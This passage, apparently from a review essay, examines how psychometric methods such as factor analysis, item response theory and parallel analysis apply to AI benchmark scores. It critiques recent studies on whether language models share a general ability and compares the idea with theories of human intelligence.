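|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.19 | −0.17 | 1.68 |
| Translation | 0.65 | −0.31 | 3.09 |
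| Coding | 0.42 | −0.48 | −3.79 |
| Planning | 0.20 | −0.98 | −7.75 |

The formula fits B and C perfectly, but no single ability comes close to fitting A.

The Rasch model is even stricter because it gives every item the same slope, so the ratio of two AI models' odds of success must be the same on every item. B and C don't meet this condition, since C's odds are 3.3 times B's on arithmetic but only 1.2 times B's on planning. When the Rasch model holds, the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability, which would justify ranking AI models by plain accuracy.

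Birnbaum doubted that real items have equal slopes. In data from 3,805 people on five English-language tests, the correlations between items and total scores varied at least five times as much as chance would explain. When slopes are unequal, the best measure of ability is a weighted count, which weights each correct answer in proportion to its item's slope. If four items have slopes of 2, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, a model that solves only the first two has a weighted count of 4 and a model that solves only the last two has a weighted count of 1, although both score 50%.

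As with the common-factor model, a good fit does not prove that an ability lies behind the scores. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins and the analyst treated the results as answers to test items. The tosses fitted the Rasch model perfectly, which is possible because the model allows everyone to have the same ability. But an analyst who used each person's number of heads to measure ability would be ranking people by luck.

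### Averages and indices without a latent ability

Most AI evaluations use none of these formulas. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that reporting average accuracy amounts to adopting classical test theory, an older approach from the early 20th century. It treats an observed score as a true score plus random error:

$$\phi = \theta + \epsilon$$

Here $\theta$ is a true score, the average score an AI model would get over many repetitions of the test. For a set of items, it is the average over those items. This differs from ability in an item response model. Since the error is whatever remains after subtracting the true score, its mean is zero by definition. The theory includes no account of why a model succeeds or whether two tests have anything in common. Borsboom (2009), in *Latent variables*, objects that a true score of this kind is defined by the testing procedure and so doesn't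 adequately represent the attribute psychologists want to measure. For Dhar and colleagues, this dependence on the procedure would be an advantage. Their $E_G$ is a true score in this sense, weighted by $Q$.

An evaluator who doesn't assume a latent ability still has to make other assumptions. Jo and Wilson point out that AI systems make errors that are not random, because their answers change with the wording of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding conversation. Asking a question a thousand times in the same words gives a very precise estimate of success with that wording. To estimate the average over all the ways people might ask it, the evaluator also has to vary the wording.

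A composite index doesn't require a latent ability either, though it is easy to mistake for one. Borsboom and colleagues use the example of socioeconomic status, which sociologists calculate from income, education and neighbourhood. Getting a raise moves someone up in status. They call this a formative model, in which the scores determine the variable. Factor and item response models are reflective, meaning they assume that the variable determines the scores. The Artificial Analysis index is formative. It rises when a model's coding score rises because it is calculated from that score, so it would be circular to say that the model codes better because its index went up.

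The same warning applies to principal components, which researchers often calculate from tables of test scores. A principal component is a weighted sum of the scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation in the scores as possible. Borsboom (2006) says that such components are "caused" by the scores in much the same way as a simple total is, so the components cannot have produced the scores.

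### Cause, disposition or useful summary

The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who distrusted explanations based on hidden mental traits, warned that anyone who forms the noun "ability" from the adjective "able" is in trouble. Whether he was right depends on what the noun is meant to refer to.

Saying that a latent ability lies behind the scores may mean that the ability causes them. Borsboom and colleagues think that the standard models make sense only if the latent variable exists independently of the test, and that the natural link between the variable and the scores is causal. Their main argument is that an analyst who estimates that John is more intelligent than Jane might be wrong, which is possible only if there is a fact about which of them is more intelligent. Someone who defines intelligence as the score on a particular test has no such fact to be wrong about. They must also accept a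 separate intelligence for every test, and cannot say that two tests measure the same thing.

The argument about error is weaker than it looks. Ellis and Junker's result implies that, if the data meet their conditions, the ranking of the models would converge on a definite order as the number of similar items grew without limit. A ranking based on 50 items can differ from that order, and so be wrong, whether or not anything inside the models explains the order. Borsboom and colleagues could still ask why the ranking converges at all, and only a realist can answer that the models differ in ability.

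They also limit their own causal claim to differences between people and reject it for what happens inside one person. They imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. Einstein looks at the numbers, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This account includes perception and memory but not intelligence. Intelligence is a variable on which Einstein differs from other people, and two people with the same amount of it may fail the same item for different reasons.

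They also describe simulations in which the structure of abilities differed from person to person, with one factor for some and two for others. A model with only one or two factors still fitted the whole group very well. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can't be a cause unless it acts within individuals. In his 2017 reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are.

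The simulations suggest that a single factor could fit the scores of a hundred AI systems even if each system solved problems in its own way. AI evaluators have a better chance than psychologists of finding out whether their subjects differ like this. Borsboom and colleagues say that nobody can test whether a success probability applies to an individual person, because that would take many repeated tests with brainwashing in between. A language model with no memory between conversations can take the same test repeatedly without remembering earlier attempts. Developers also save copies of a model during training, so they could check whether its scores rise and fall together over time in the same pattern as they do across models.

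A second possible meaning, which Borsboom and colleagues do not list separately, is that a latent ability is a disposition, a fact about what something would do in certain conditions. Sugar, for example, is soluble even when it is dry. *Capabilities* (2024) treats capabilities as dispositions that lie within whatever has them. A student who has learned to program in C++ could lose that capability only through some change in her brain. By contrast, the "capability" to give orders may come entirely from someone else's permission.

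The simplest definition of a disposition, from the philosopher David Lewis's discussion as quoted in *Extended Intelligence* (2022), is that a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if it would give that response on receiving the stimulus. The known difficulty is that something may interfere. If a filter blocks certain questions before they reach a model, the model would not answer them if a user asked, yet we would still want to say that it is able to. *Extended Intelligence* disputes the standard counterexamples of this kind, and suggests that even if such conditionals can't define dispositions, dispositions may still imply them.

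The dispositional reading requires much less than a common cause. A model could have thousands of separate dispositions, one for each kind of problem, with nothing connecting them.

On the third, instrumental reading, $\theta$ or $\eta$ is a number that summarizes a table of scores and helps predict new ones. Borsboom and colleagues object that this reading gives no reason to prefer a factor model's weights to any others, and doesn't explain why the predictions succeed. An evaluator can easily answer the first objection by choosing the weights that best predict scores on tasks left out of the calculation. The second objection is fair, but many users of AI evaluations only want the prediction.

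Dhar and colleagues use the word "realism" without separating these meanings. They include the operationalist position that being intelligent simply means doing well on a fixed set of tasks, whereas Borsboom and colleagues treat operationalism as an alternative to realism. Someone can therefore reject a hidden cause and still be a realist in Dhar and colleagues' sense.

### What different claims about AI require

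Ordinary statements about AI systems differ a good deal in how much they assume:

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| C averages 0.69 on these four tasks | Nothing about a latent ability |
| C will probably beat B on a fifth task | The pattern in past scores continues |
| This model could do the task with a better prompt | The model has the disposition |
| Training improved its reasoning, so its scores rose on every reasoning test | One property causes the scores |
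| It solved this problem because it reasons well | That property acts inside this model |

A latent variable can be used for prediction if it summarizes the scores well enough, whether or not it causes them. This holds even for some fairly sophisticated methods. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency* describes adaptive testing, in which a program picks each new question to suit its current estimate of the model's ability. Two models may then answer almost entirely different questions and still get scores on one scale. That common scale depends heavily on the item response formula, because the questions must all measure the same variable and their difficulties must have been estimated accurately from earlier results.

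Claims about what a model could do require the dispositional reading of "latent ability". *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes capabilities that are latent in a model, which prompting or steering can bring out, from capabilities that are absent, which the model would need training to acquire. "Latent" here means present but not displayed, and doesn't imply a common factor. Under an ordinary prompt, latent and absent capabilities produce the same low score. One successful prompt can show that a capability was there, provided the prompt doesn't give away the answer, but even many failures can't show that it was absent, because another prompt might have worked.

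A causal claim needs evidence from changing the model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of Truong and Koyejo's book, adopts the causal standard for AI evaluation. It gives the example of a coding benchmark with questions taken from a popular tutorial site. The benchmark's scores are stable from one run to the next, but the top models are the ones that trained on that site, so the differences in scores are caused by memorisation. To show that training improved "reasoning", a developer would need to find gains across reasoning tests roughly in proportion to the tests' loadings, including on tests unlike anything in the new training data.

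Even that would not establish why a model solved a particular problem. The model might have reasoned its way to the answer, recalled a similar solution or guessed. Testing the model on the same problem with different numbers, or studying its internal computations, could help distinguish these possibilities.

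## How many dimensions AI benchmark scores have

The number of dimensions in a matrix of benchmark scores is how many numbers per model it takes to reproduce the matrix reasonably well, whatever causes the scores. If one number is enough, a single index loses little information, but if it takes five, two models with the same index may be good at quite different things. Estimates published since 2023 range from one to eight.

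### Counting dimensions

The calculation starts from the correlations between benchmarks. Suppose we have two mathematics tests and two translation tests. Tests of the same subject correlate at 0.8, and tests of different subjects at 0.5. If we rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, the total variance is 4.

The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most of this variance. Each later component is uncorrelated with the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. The variance captured by each component is its eigenvalue. Here the eigenvalues are 2.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so the first component captures 70% of the total. It is an average of all four tests, and the second is the difference between mathematics and translation.

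Four tests give four components unless some of the tests are redundant, so the analyst needs a rule for how many components to keep. Kaiser's rule is to keep components with an eigenvalue above 1, because they capture more variance than a single test has. It gives one dimension here, even though the tests fall into two clear pairs. If tests of different subjects correlated at 0.3, the second eigenvalue would be 1.2 and the rule would give two dimensions.

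Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, allows for chance. Unrelated tests still correlate a little in any finite sample, so even random data have some eigenvalues above 1. The analyst simulates random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds nearly all the simulated ones in the same position. With few models, chance correlations are larger and the rule is stricter. Wang uses a standard approximation for the largest eigenvalue that $k$ unrelated tests and $n$ models can be expected to produce:

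$$\left(1 + \sqrt{k/n}\right)^2$$

With 12 tests, parallel analysis sets a cutoff for the largest eigenvalue of about 1.8 for 96 models and about 1.07 for 10,000 models. The Kaiser rule uses a cutoff of 1, so the two methods nearly agree when there are many models.

Factor analysis, unlike principal components, separates the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each test. In the example, each test shares 0.8 of its variance with the others, for a total of 3.2. A general factor accounts for 2.6 of this (81%), and a factor for the difference between the subjects accounts for 0.6 (19%).

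The analyst can also rotate the factors, describing the same solution with different axes. One rotation of this example has a mathematics factor and a translation factor, which correlate at 0.625 and each account for half of the shared variance. It fits the data exactly as well as the first description. Reports of "one factor with 81%" and "two equal factors" can therefore describe identical scores. A percentage means little unless we know whether it is a share of total or shared variance and whether the analyst rotated the factors.

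### Results from 2023 to 2026

Burnell and colleagues published the first factor analysis of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, in 2023. They analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and kept three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. According to Kearns, comprehension accounted for the most shared variance (33%) and correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The three-factor model scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, below the usual minimum of 0.90. Burnell and colleagues attributed the poor fit to the small sample.

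For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) downloaded results for 3,862 models from a public leaderboard in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591 models and 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human mental abilities.

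The researchers had planned a model with a general factor above four narrower abilities, such as reasoning and specialist knowledge, but it gave impossible results, including negative variances. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, as did a model with two unrestricted factors. They accepted a model with a general factor that influences all 12 tests, a second factor for knowledge and reading, and extra correlations between three pairs of similar tests. The general factor accounts for 65.6% of the total variance. Because they chose this structure after seeing the others fail, it needs to be tested on new data.

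The tests were also rather alike. Nine of the 12 used questions from one benchmark, MMLU, and the three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this similarity may have inflated the general factor. They also note that benchmarks have many more questions than human tests, which reduces random error and so raises correlations. Among tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63.

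Later studies of different benchmarks also found one large dimension. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Its principal component analysis gave a general component and a much smaller second one. Epoch AI called the second "Claudiness" because it distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at agentic tasks and weak at vision. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis gave one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

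In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. According to Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), they used Kaiser's rule and a threshold for the cumulative variance explained. With 44 benchmarks, a component that explains only 2.3% of the total variance can pass Kaiser's rule. Wang's approximation gives eigenvalues as high as 3.4 for 44 unrelated benchmarks and 60 models, so parallel analysis might have kept fewer than eight factors.

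The strong first dimension also appears outside exam-style benchmarks. Wang compared model rankings from accuracy benchmarks, human votes and language-model judges, and found an average rank correlation of 0.75. The rankings being compared had only 10 to 31 models in common, but the results suggest that a shared scoring format doesn't fully explain why benchmarks agree.

### Model size

Kearns argues that the general factor in these studies is largely a proxy for model size. The evidence comes from 4,395 openly available models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems on which earlier language models did worse than the average human rater. In one subtask, models must identify the shape that drawing code produces, and in another they must detect sarcasm.

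The subtasks had an average correlation of 0.64, and parallel analysis gave five factors. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and the number of parameters explained 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns then fitted a curve relating parameter count to each subtask's scores and correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell to 0.48, the first eigenvalue fell from 11.7 to 9.3, and parallel analysis gave six factors.

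Size therefore explains part of the positive manifold but not most of it. The correlation that remains after accounting for size is 0.48, about as high as the average correlation between human mental tests. It would be close to zero if size explained everything. Some of this correlation could still be an effect of scale, because two models with the same number of parameters may have been trained on very different amounts of data.

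Kearns also built a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences the factors directly. Its three main factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, and Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor was illusory. But for this model Kearns also transformed the scores to stretch out differences near the guessing rate and near 100%. On a two-choice subtask, for example, a rise from 90% to 98% then counts for more than a rise from 75% to 90%.

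The transformation alone broke up the dominant factor. When Kearns fitted a version with transformed scores and no size term, the main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, and adding size barely changed the split. Kearns also let the factors correlate, and the four-test example shows that correlated factors can have similar shares even when the scores have a strong general dimension. In the structured model, all three main factors still tracked size.

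It is also unclear whether evaluators should control for model size. Ten-year-olds do better than six-year-olds on almost every mental test, and controlling for age would lower the correlations between tests, but the older children really can do more. Controlling for size shows only whether models of the same size differ consistently across tasks. This is useful to someone comparing training methods, but it matters less to a buyer, who benefits from a larger model's ability whatever its source.

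Besides assessing the structured model's fit, Kearns tested how well it predicted scores on a subtask not used to estimate the capabilities, and compared it with an alternative based on principal components. Both methods were calibrated on the lowest-scoring 80% of AI models and tested on the rest. The structured model had lower error on 12 of the 19 subtasks and on average (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant. About 70% of the difference in average error came from one subtask, which asks when a person could have done something.

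### Release date

Developers of the leading models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release dates raise a similar concern, because if two otherwise unrelated skills both improve over time, and release date explains half the variance in each, scores on them will correlate at 0.5 across models.

Zhu took scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The main analysis covers 96 model configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting) with results on all 12 chosen benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work or tasks that require software tools. In one, an agent carries out banking procedures for a simulated customer.

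The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above the 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed, and the second was 0.91, below the corresponding threshold of 1.57. Parallel analysis, Kaiser's rule and the shape of the eigenvalue plot all indicated one factor. Zhu reports that the first factor explained 74.5% of the shared variance, but this figure comes from a three-factor solution, which none of those methods supported. In a one-factor solution, the share would be 100% by definition. The first factor Zhu reports explained about 65% of the total variance, so the 74.5% is not comparable with the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found.

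Release date explained about half the variation in the first factor ($R^2 = 0.505$). When Zhu removed the linear time trend from every benchmark, the factor's share of the shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this fall ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the fall could be large or zero. Parallel analysis still gave one factor after the adjustment.

Like size, release date partly reflects real differences between models. Newer models are trained with better methods and more data, and Zhu notes that adjusting for date removes real progress along with everything else that changes over time. The adjusted figures are most useful for comparing models released at about the same time.

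### A structural test and a predictive test

Zhu mainly wanted to know whether the economic benchmarks measure something that the others do not. Under the rule set before the analysis, they did not form a separate factor, because the date-adjusted scores had only one factor. In the three-factor solution, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same factor, but the three factors were strongly correlated and the loadings were uncertain.

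The predictive test gave a different result. Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either three factors or a single index, which was the plain average of the other benchmarks. (Zhu's description of the method once names the first factor as the baseline, but the reported comparison uses the average.) To keep the test fair, Zhu re-estimated the factors each time without the models whose scores were to be predicted.

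With ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large weights, the average explained 77.1% of the variance in the held-out economic scores and the three factors explained 80.8%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced the squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. Predictions improved clearly for three of the four economic benchmarks. They also improved for the other eight benchmarks, by 0.048 on average.

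The first factor alone explained only 11% of the variance, while release timing and scale explained 46%. Using that factor as the baseline would have made the three-factor version look far better than it was. The poor result also suggests that the factor used in the prediction test was not a good measure of general performance, even though the first factor had the largest share in the structural analysis.

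The choice of prediction method matters even more. Zhu repeated the comparison with random forests and gradient boosting, which predict by repeatedly splitting the models into groups. With both methods, the three factors did worse than the average on all four economic benchmarks, and the squared error rose by 0.23 and 0.18 for the two methods. The tree-based methods also predicted less accurately than ridge regression, probably because 96 models are too few for methods this flexible. This is a reason to trust the linear result more, but the advantage of several factors depends on the method.

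Even the linear result does not show that the scores have more than one dimension, because three factors could predict better than a plain average even if a single ability lies behind all 12 benchmarks. Some benchmarks may measure that ability much more precisely than others, and the best single index would give those more weight. A plain average weights every benchmark equally, while a regression on three factors can partly adjust the weights. Comparing the three factors with the best-weighted single index would test this explanation.

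Zhu attributes the disagreement to the two tests having different thresholds. A second factor passes parallel analysis only if it explains more variance than chance would produce, which is a lot with 96 models. A factor that explains less can still improve predictions slightly but reliably. It is reasonable to use three factors to forecast a missing score if they help, but this would not justify calling "economic ability" a separate capability.

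### Range restriction

The number of dimensions also depends on how much the models differ in overall performance. Suppose a model's score on each test is its general ability plus something specific to that test, and that ability has a variance of 4 and the specific part a variance of 1. Any two tests then correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. If an evaluator keeps only models of similar ability, so that the variance in ability falls to 1, the correlation between the same tests drops to 0.5. This effect, called range restriction, occurs because general ability now accounts for less of the difference between models.

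Wang measured the effect with a quantity called effective dimensionality, calculated from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Effective dimensionality is 1 if a single component accounts for all the variance, and equals the number of tests if they are all uncorrelated. Unlike the count from a retention rule, it doesn't have to be a whole number. For 12 tests that all correlate at 0.8 it is 1.5, and if the correlations drop to 0.5 it is 3.2. In the example above, range restriction would more than double the effective dimensionality, even though there is still only one ability.

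Wang compared whole leaderboards with the half of the models that had the highest average scores:

| Scores | All models | Top half |
|---|---|---|
| 12 benchmarks, 295 models | 2.11 | 4.80 |
| 6 benchmarks, 458 models | 1.88 | 2.86 |
| 7 LiveBench categories, 37 models | 2.63 | 4.74 |

For the 12 benchmarks, these values imply that the typical correlation fell from about 0.65 to about 0.37. Controlling for model size in the top half only raised the effective dimensionality from 4.80 to 5.11, so size was not the main reason for the correlation that remained. Wang also reports a case where effective dimensionality fell, from 7.12 for 49 models on 31 varied benchmarks to 5.71 for the strongest models, though this is a small sample for so many benchmarks.

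Effective dimensionality reflects random error as well as ability, and error makes up more of the differences between closely matched models. Values of nearly five for strong models and two for weak ones therefore don't mean that the models have that many abilities. Selecting models by their average score also lowers the correlations directly, which probably explains part of the disagreement between Wang's older and newer benchmarks.

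Some of the differences among the best models are real, however. Among the top half of models in the 12-benchmark data, the second component separated benchmarks that emphasise reasoning, such as MATH, from those that emphasise knowledge, such as MMLU. Two models with the same average could therefore differ in a way that matters to a user, even though the leaderboard as a whole looks close to one-dimensional.

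### Whether the general factor has declined

Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor grew stronger until early 2024, then weakened as developers began to specialise. The data are scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, with 58% of the scores missing. Krakauer grouped the models into four periods and calculated the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and the programming test HumanEval.

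| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The first and last periods provide almost no evidence. Four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component that explains about 72% of the variance on average with three models, and about 60% with four. The 79% and 64% in the table are only slightly higher. Krakauer calls the two-factor structure in the last period a descriptive observation, because parallel analysis is impossible with four models.

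That structure rests on a second eigenvalue of 1.88, above Kaiser's limit of 1. This figure is too high because the calculation uses one formula for variance to standardise the scores and another to correlate them. The correct value is 1.41, which is unremarkable because scores from four models can have at most three components with any variance, and their eigenvalues must average 1.33.

The fall from 92% to 80% between the two middle periods has better support. Both figures are well above what chance would normally produce, and with a fifth benchmark included, the share fell from 92% to 77%. But each period has only seven or eight models, and Krakauer gives no margin of error for the difference. Parallel analysis did not support a second factor in any period that Krakauer could test.

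Range restriction could also have caused the fall. The average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between these periods, which left less room for models to differ, so small differences specific to each test would count for more. Krakauer attributes the fall to divergence between the models' designs. The scores fit both explanations, and comparing periods with the same spread of overall performance would help to distinguish them.

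When Krakauer instead added models one at a time in order of release, the first component on the four benchmarks always explained more than 90% of the variance. The large differences between old and new models in the pooled data could hide a recent decline. Removing the time trend from the five-benchmark data lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%, and parallel analysis still gave one component.

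Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between skills. After the first component was removed from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Most of this follows from arithmetic. The first component was close to a plain average of the five scores, so what is left after subtracting it must add up to about zero, and high remainders have to be offset by low ones. Five remainders of equal variance that add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25, whatever the models are like.

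The remainders for MATH and GPQA correlated at 0.59, and those for GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. This may mean that models good at hard science and mathematics differ somewhat from those good at routine arithmetic and programming, but it isn't evidence that improving at one pair of skills makes a model worse at the other.

### Why the counts differ

The studies used different numbers of models and tests, which changes how large an eigenvalue chance can produce. The noise limit in this table comes from the approximation that Wang uses:

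| Study | Models | Tests | Noise limit | Factors or components kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 3.4 | 8 |
| Krakauer, five benchmarks | 19 | 5 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1.3 | 1, then 2 to fit |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 1.1 | 5 |

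Parallel analysis can detect small factors in a large sample, which is probably one reason Kearns found five. The number of factors also depends on the rule used to count them. For the same scores in Zhu's data, Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis gave one factor, while the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards better fit and penalises extra parameters, gave four. No rule is reliably right, and Ilić and Gignac cite a finding that parallel analysis gives the wrong number in about a quarter of cases.

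The choice of tests can also create or remove a factor. In the example with two mathematics tests and two translation tests, the second eigenvalue was 0.8, so Kaiser's rule gave one dimension. With four tests of each subject and the same correlations, the second eigenvalue would be 1.4 and the rule would give two. The models would be the same, but the extra tests would increase the variance due to the contrast between mathematics and translation.

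A test battery can also miss a dimension because none of its tests measure it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a set of visual pattern puzzles and found that the scores barely correlated with the models' averages on standard benchmarks (0.09). Ten models are too few to show that puzzle scores and benchmark averages are unrelated, but a factor analysis without visual tests could not have detected any separate visual dimension.

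Choosing which models to include also takes some judgement, since one model may appear at several reasoning settings or in many slightly modified copies. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the first factor's share of the shared variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. Transforming the scores to stretch differences near the floor and ceiling raised it to 91.8%, but a similar transformation had split up the dominant factor in Kearns's data.

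An evaluator should therefore choose models and tests that suit the comparison. A single index is a reasonable summary of a leaderboard that runs from weak models to strong ones, because it captures most of the differences between them. It leaves out much more when the models are all near the top, so a buyer choosing between a few leading models should look at how scores vary among similarly strong models.

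## What could produce a general factor

A single ability is one of several possible explanations for the large first dimension in AI benchmark scores. Psychologists have debated a similar question for over a century, because people's scores on mental tests also correlate positively. They call the general factor in these scores *g*.

### Spearman's common function and Thomson's dice

The English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared ratings of schoolchildren's intelligence with how well they could tell apart similar tones, shades and weights. At a village school, the ratings correlated with the sensory tests at 0.38 on average. The ratings correlated with one another at 0.55, and the sensory tests with one another at 0.25. Spearman combined these figures in a ratio:

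$$\frac{0.38}{\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.25}} \approx 1$$

This ratio should be 1 if both kinds of measure reflect the same thing plus unrelated errors, and lower if they reflect two different things. Spearman calculated it for twelve more pairs of groups of measures and got an average of 1.00. He inferred that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all depend on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", though he wanted much more evidence before accepting this as a general principle.

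Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show that a hierarchy of correlations between tests doesn't imply a general factor. If someone throws a set of dice, then leaves half on the table and throws the rest again, the two totals correlate at 0.5 because they share half the dice. Thomson used 145 dice to represent the causes of success on ten imaginary tests. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each, and the other 36 counted towards between two and five. There was no general factor because no die counted towards all ten tests.

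Thomson and his students threw all the dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class, and analysed the totals as if they were marks. Spearman's criterion for a general factor was a value of about 1, and the dice gave 1.04. Thomson worked out that more than 1,000 boys would be needed to begin to distinguish these correlations from those produced by a real general factor. He concluded that Spearman's calculations could not establish general ability, but he did not conclude that it was a fiction.

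Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand, but chance can produce them too. Suppose there are 1,000 independent elements of equal importance, and each test score is the sum of 500 of them drawn at random. Any two tests then share about 250 elements and correlate at about 250/500, or 0.5. More generally, if two tests draw on proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the elements, the expected correlation, as given by Tredoux (2025) in *A Gaggle of g's*, is

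$$r_{12} = \sqrt{p_1 p_2} = \sqrt{p_1} \times \sqrt{p_2}$$

This has the same form as the common-factor model, in which each correlation is the product of two loadings. A factor analysis would therefore find one general factor, with a loading of 0.71 for every test that uses half the elements. Spearman's ratio would also be 1, since $0.5/\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 1$. Yet with ten such tests, only about one of the 1,000 elements would contribute to all ten.

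Tredoux objects that Thomson merely cut general ability into pieces, since any of the elements can help with any test. The objection is partly right, because the factor does correspond to something general. A person's total over all 1,000 elements would correlate with each test at 0.71, the same as the factor loading. But the total differs from a single ability, because two people could have the same total and few strengths in common, and teaching someone one element would raise their scores on only about half of the tests.

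### Skills that help one another

Mutualism explains the correlations by how skills develop. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues adapted equations that biologists use for species that benefit each other. Children with better short-term memory, for example, find it easier to develop good strategies, and good strategies make their memory more efficient. If $x_i$ is the level of skill $i$, the model is

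$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

The first term describes growth at rate $a_i$ towards a limit $K_i$, which depends on things like the speed and size of the neural system involved. The second term adds the help from other skills, where $M_{ij}$ is how much skill $j$ helps skill $i$. Growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

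Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 skills each. The limits averaged 3 and were independent, so a person with a high limit for memory was no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for language. With every $M_{ij}$ set to 0.05, skills settle at an average of 12, because $12 = 3 + 15 \times 0.05 \times 12$. Solving the 16 equations together gives

$$x_i = \frac{K_i + 0.2\,(K_1 + \dots + K_{16})}{1.05}$$

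Every skill therefore includes a fifth of the sum of all 16 limits, so any two skills should correlate at 0.51. The simulated correlations were close to 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well. When the skills did not help one another, the correlations were close to zero.

In this model, raising one limit by 1 raises that skill by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19. If a single ability were the only link between skills, practising one of them would not affect the rest. Mutualism also predicts that early scores correlate only weakly with later ones, because the skills start out undeveloped and uncorrelated. A 1949 study found almost no correlation between test results in the first three years of life and those at age 18, though tests for infants also measure rather different things from tests for adults.

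Savi, Marsman and van der Maas (2021), in *Evolving networks of human intelligence*, cite six studies as evidence for mutualism over a single general ability. Van der Maas proposed the theory, so the review is not neutral, but they acknowledge a gap in the evidence. If skills become correlated because improving one helps improve others, the correlations should strengthen as children grow up, and findings on whether they do are mixed.

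### A shared bottleneck

Process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's idea, but the overlap is not random. In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) argue that mental tests share mainly executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or suppressing an obvious but wrong answer. In one of their examples, the test-taker must continue the series 2, 4, 8 with 9, 12, 14 or 20. Most people think of 16, which isn't offered, so they have to drop the doubling rule and look for another, such as adding 2, then 4, then 6, which gives 14. Psychologists would class this as a numerical test, but puzzles about shapes also require people to discard a first idea.

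According to the theory, no single process contributes to every item. Different kinds of process also can't make up for one another. If an item has a verbal part and an executive part, the chance of success is the product of the chances of managing each:

| Chance of managing the executive part | Success if verbal chance is 0.6 | Success if verbal chance is 0.9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
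| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.27 |

Verbal skill makes little difference to people who usually fail the executive part. Tests with different content should therefore correlate more strongly among less able people, as Spearman and later researchers found. The theory also fits the finding that people's slowest reaction times are more closely related to *g* than their fastest ones, if the slowest reactions result from lapses of attention. A theory with a single cause is compatible with both findings but does not predict either.

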